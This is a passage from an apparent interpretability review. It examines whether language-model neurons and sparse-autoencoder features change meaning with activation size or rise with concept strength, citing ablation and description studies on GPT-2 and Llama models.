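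This is good evidence that weak negative gates matter in those neurons. It is only weak evidence about typical neurons, since altering a random 1% did much less harm. It also doesn't prove that a model needs the dip below zero to learn grammar, because a trained model can depend on part of a curve that another model would learn to do without. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) gives an example involving large positive gate values. Suppressing them harmed small models trained with SwiGLU, yet models trained from the start with a gate that closes again at large values did about as well, within roughly 0.1%.

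### Does the meaning change with the size of the activation?

People usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) shows how this can mislead, although its example comes from an image network. The paper divides each neuron's activations into eight equal intervals between zero and the maximum. One neuron responded to dogs at low activations and to snow at the highest, so descriptions based on the top images missed the dogs.

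The strongest activations also account for a small part of a unit's overall response. For a ReLU unit under white noise, the 0.1% of inputs that activate it most contribute 2.3% of the mean squared activation. This share would be higher for neurons that are almost inactive on all but a few inputs.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) compares two ways of describing neurons in language models. The first uses the texts that activate a neuron most. The second uses only the model's weights to split each neuron's weight vectors into simpler directions, each of which favours a small set of words. Another language model then describes each direction from the words it favours and the texts that activate it most, and combines the descriptions into one for the neuron's positive activations and one for its negative activations. The researchers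 tried four ways of combining the descriptions, and keeping the signs separate worked best.

The test covered 150 random neurons from three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For each text, a language model judged which description explained the activation better, and a win counted only if the verdict stayed the same when the order of the descriptions was reversed. The weight-based descriptions had their largest advantage over the strongest activation-based ones on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100 texts, they nearly tied with a second baseline that used both the top texts and the words that the weights favour.

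So descriptions based on a neuron's top examples do get worse further down the list. But examples ranked 100 to 500 still activate the neuron strongly, so the comparison doesn't test weak activations. It also doesn't show that a neuron's meaning changes with the size of its activation, because a neuron may respond to several things at the same strength. *NeuronScope* (2026) emphasises this when it argues against forcing a single description on neurons with several distinct meanings.

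Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested activation ranges more directly. Their "neurons" are single entries of the vector between layers, not MLP neurons. They collected each entry's values for texts on different topics, such as business or sport, and found that the distribution for each topic was roughly bell-shaped and that the mean often differed between topics. They then tried to make the model fail at recognising one topic by setting a large share of the entries to zero, either always or only when an entry's value was within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean for that topic. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on news stories (AG-News) and encyclopedia articles (DBPedia-14).

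| Model and texts | Target topic, all values | Target topic, range only | Other topics, all values | Other topics, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

Restricting the range did somewhat less damage to the other topics and almost the same damage to the target. Some of this advantage would arise anyway, because the restricted version sets fewer values to zero. The large losses for Llama also suggest that the ranges overlap heavily. If the values for two topics have the same standard deviation and their means are one standard deviation apart, the range for one topic covers 93% of the other's values.

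A unit can also have different activation ranges for different topics without having an unusual response function. Suppose a unit outputs its projection z, and z averages 1 for business stories and −1 for sports stories. The two topics then have different ranges, although the response curve is a straight line. Haider and colleagues show that the size of an activation contains information about the topic, which is useful for editing a model. A researcher would need to find different filters in the two ranges to show that the unit responds to different patterns at low and high activations.

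### Does a feature rise with the strength of its concept?

A feature of a standard sparse autoencoder has a known response curve. The encoder projects the layer's vector onto one direction, adds a bias and applies ReLU, so the feature is zero up to a threshold and then rises linearly. Some autoencoders instead keep only a fixed number of the largest features for each token, so a feature can fall to zero even as its own projection rises, because other features have become larger.

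A feature's name doesn't show whether its activation rises with the strength of the *concept*. A feature named "heat" might activate more strongly for "boiling" than for "warm", or equally for both. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), automated methods infer a feature's concept from the inputs that activate it strongly, so the name mainly reflects the top of the curve. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature by the presence or absence of a single concept, which leaves out degrees. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) ignores the size of activations by default because researchers don't yet understand it well.

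No published study seems to have plotted a feature's activation against an independent measure of its concept's strength. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It compared the 20 strongest features for words about water with those for matching temperatures in Celsius. "Boiling water" and 100 °C had none in common. "Ice", "hail", "snow", "frost" and "sleet" each shared one with their temperatures, a general feature for winter weather and clothing. The average overlap was 0.016 for matching pairs and 0.012 for pairs that didn't match, on a scale from 0 to 1. These features seem to mark groups of words more than they track temperature. But the comparison only covers which features are among the strongest, so a shared feature's activation could still vary with temperature.

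Other studies show that the size of an activation carries some information. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one set of features for four language models and found that a feature's activations on the same tokens correlated across models. The size is partly reproducible, but it could reflect something other than strength, such as how typical the wording is. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) found that partly suppressing features, instead of switching them off, was especially good at removing one concept precisely. Haider and colleagues likewise found that restricting the activation range reduced the side effects of removing sparse-autoencoder features.

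There is also reason to expect some curves to fall. A specific feature can take over the direction of a more general one, which then stays inactive where it should be active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this *feature absorption*. For example, a general feature for heat might rise from "cool" to "hot" and then drop to zero at "boiling" because a separate feature for boiling has replaced it. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found a related instability, in which adding a compatible adjective to a noun can switch off many of the features active for the noun alone.

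A direct test would take little work. A researcher could insert temperatures from 0 to 100 °C into the same set of sentences and plot one feature's activation against temperature. Recording the projection before the ReLU would show whether it keeps rising where the activation is flat at zero. If the activation drops at high temperatures, the researcher should check whether a more specific feature becomes active at the same point.
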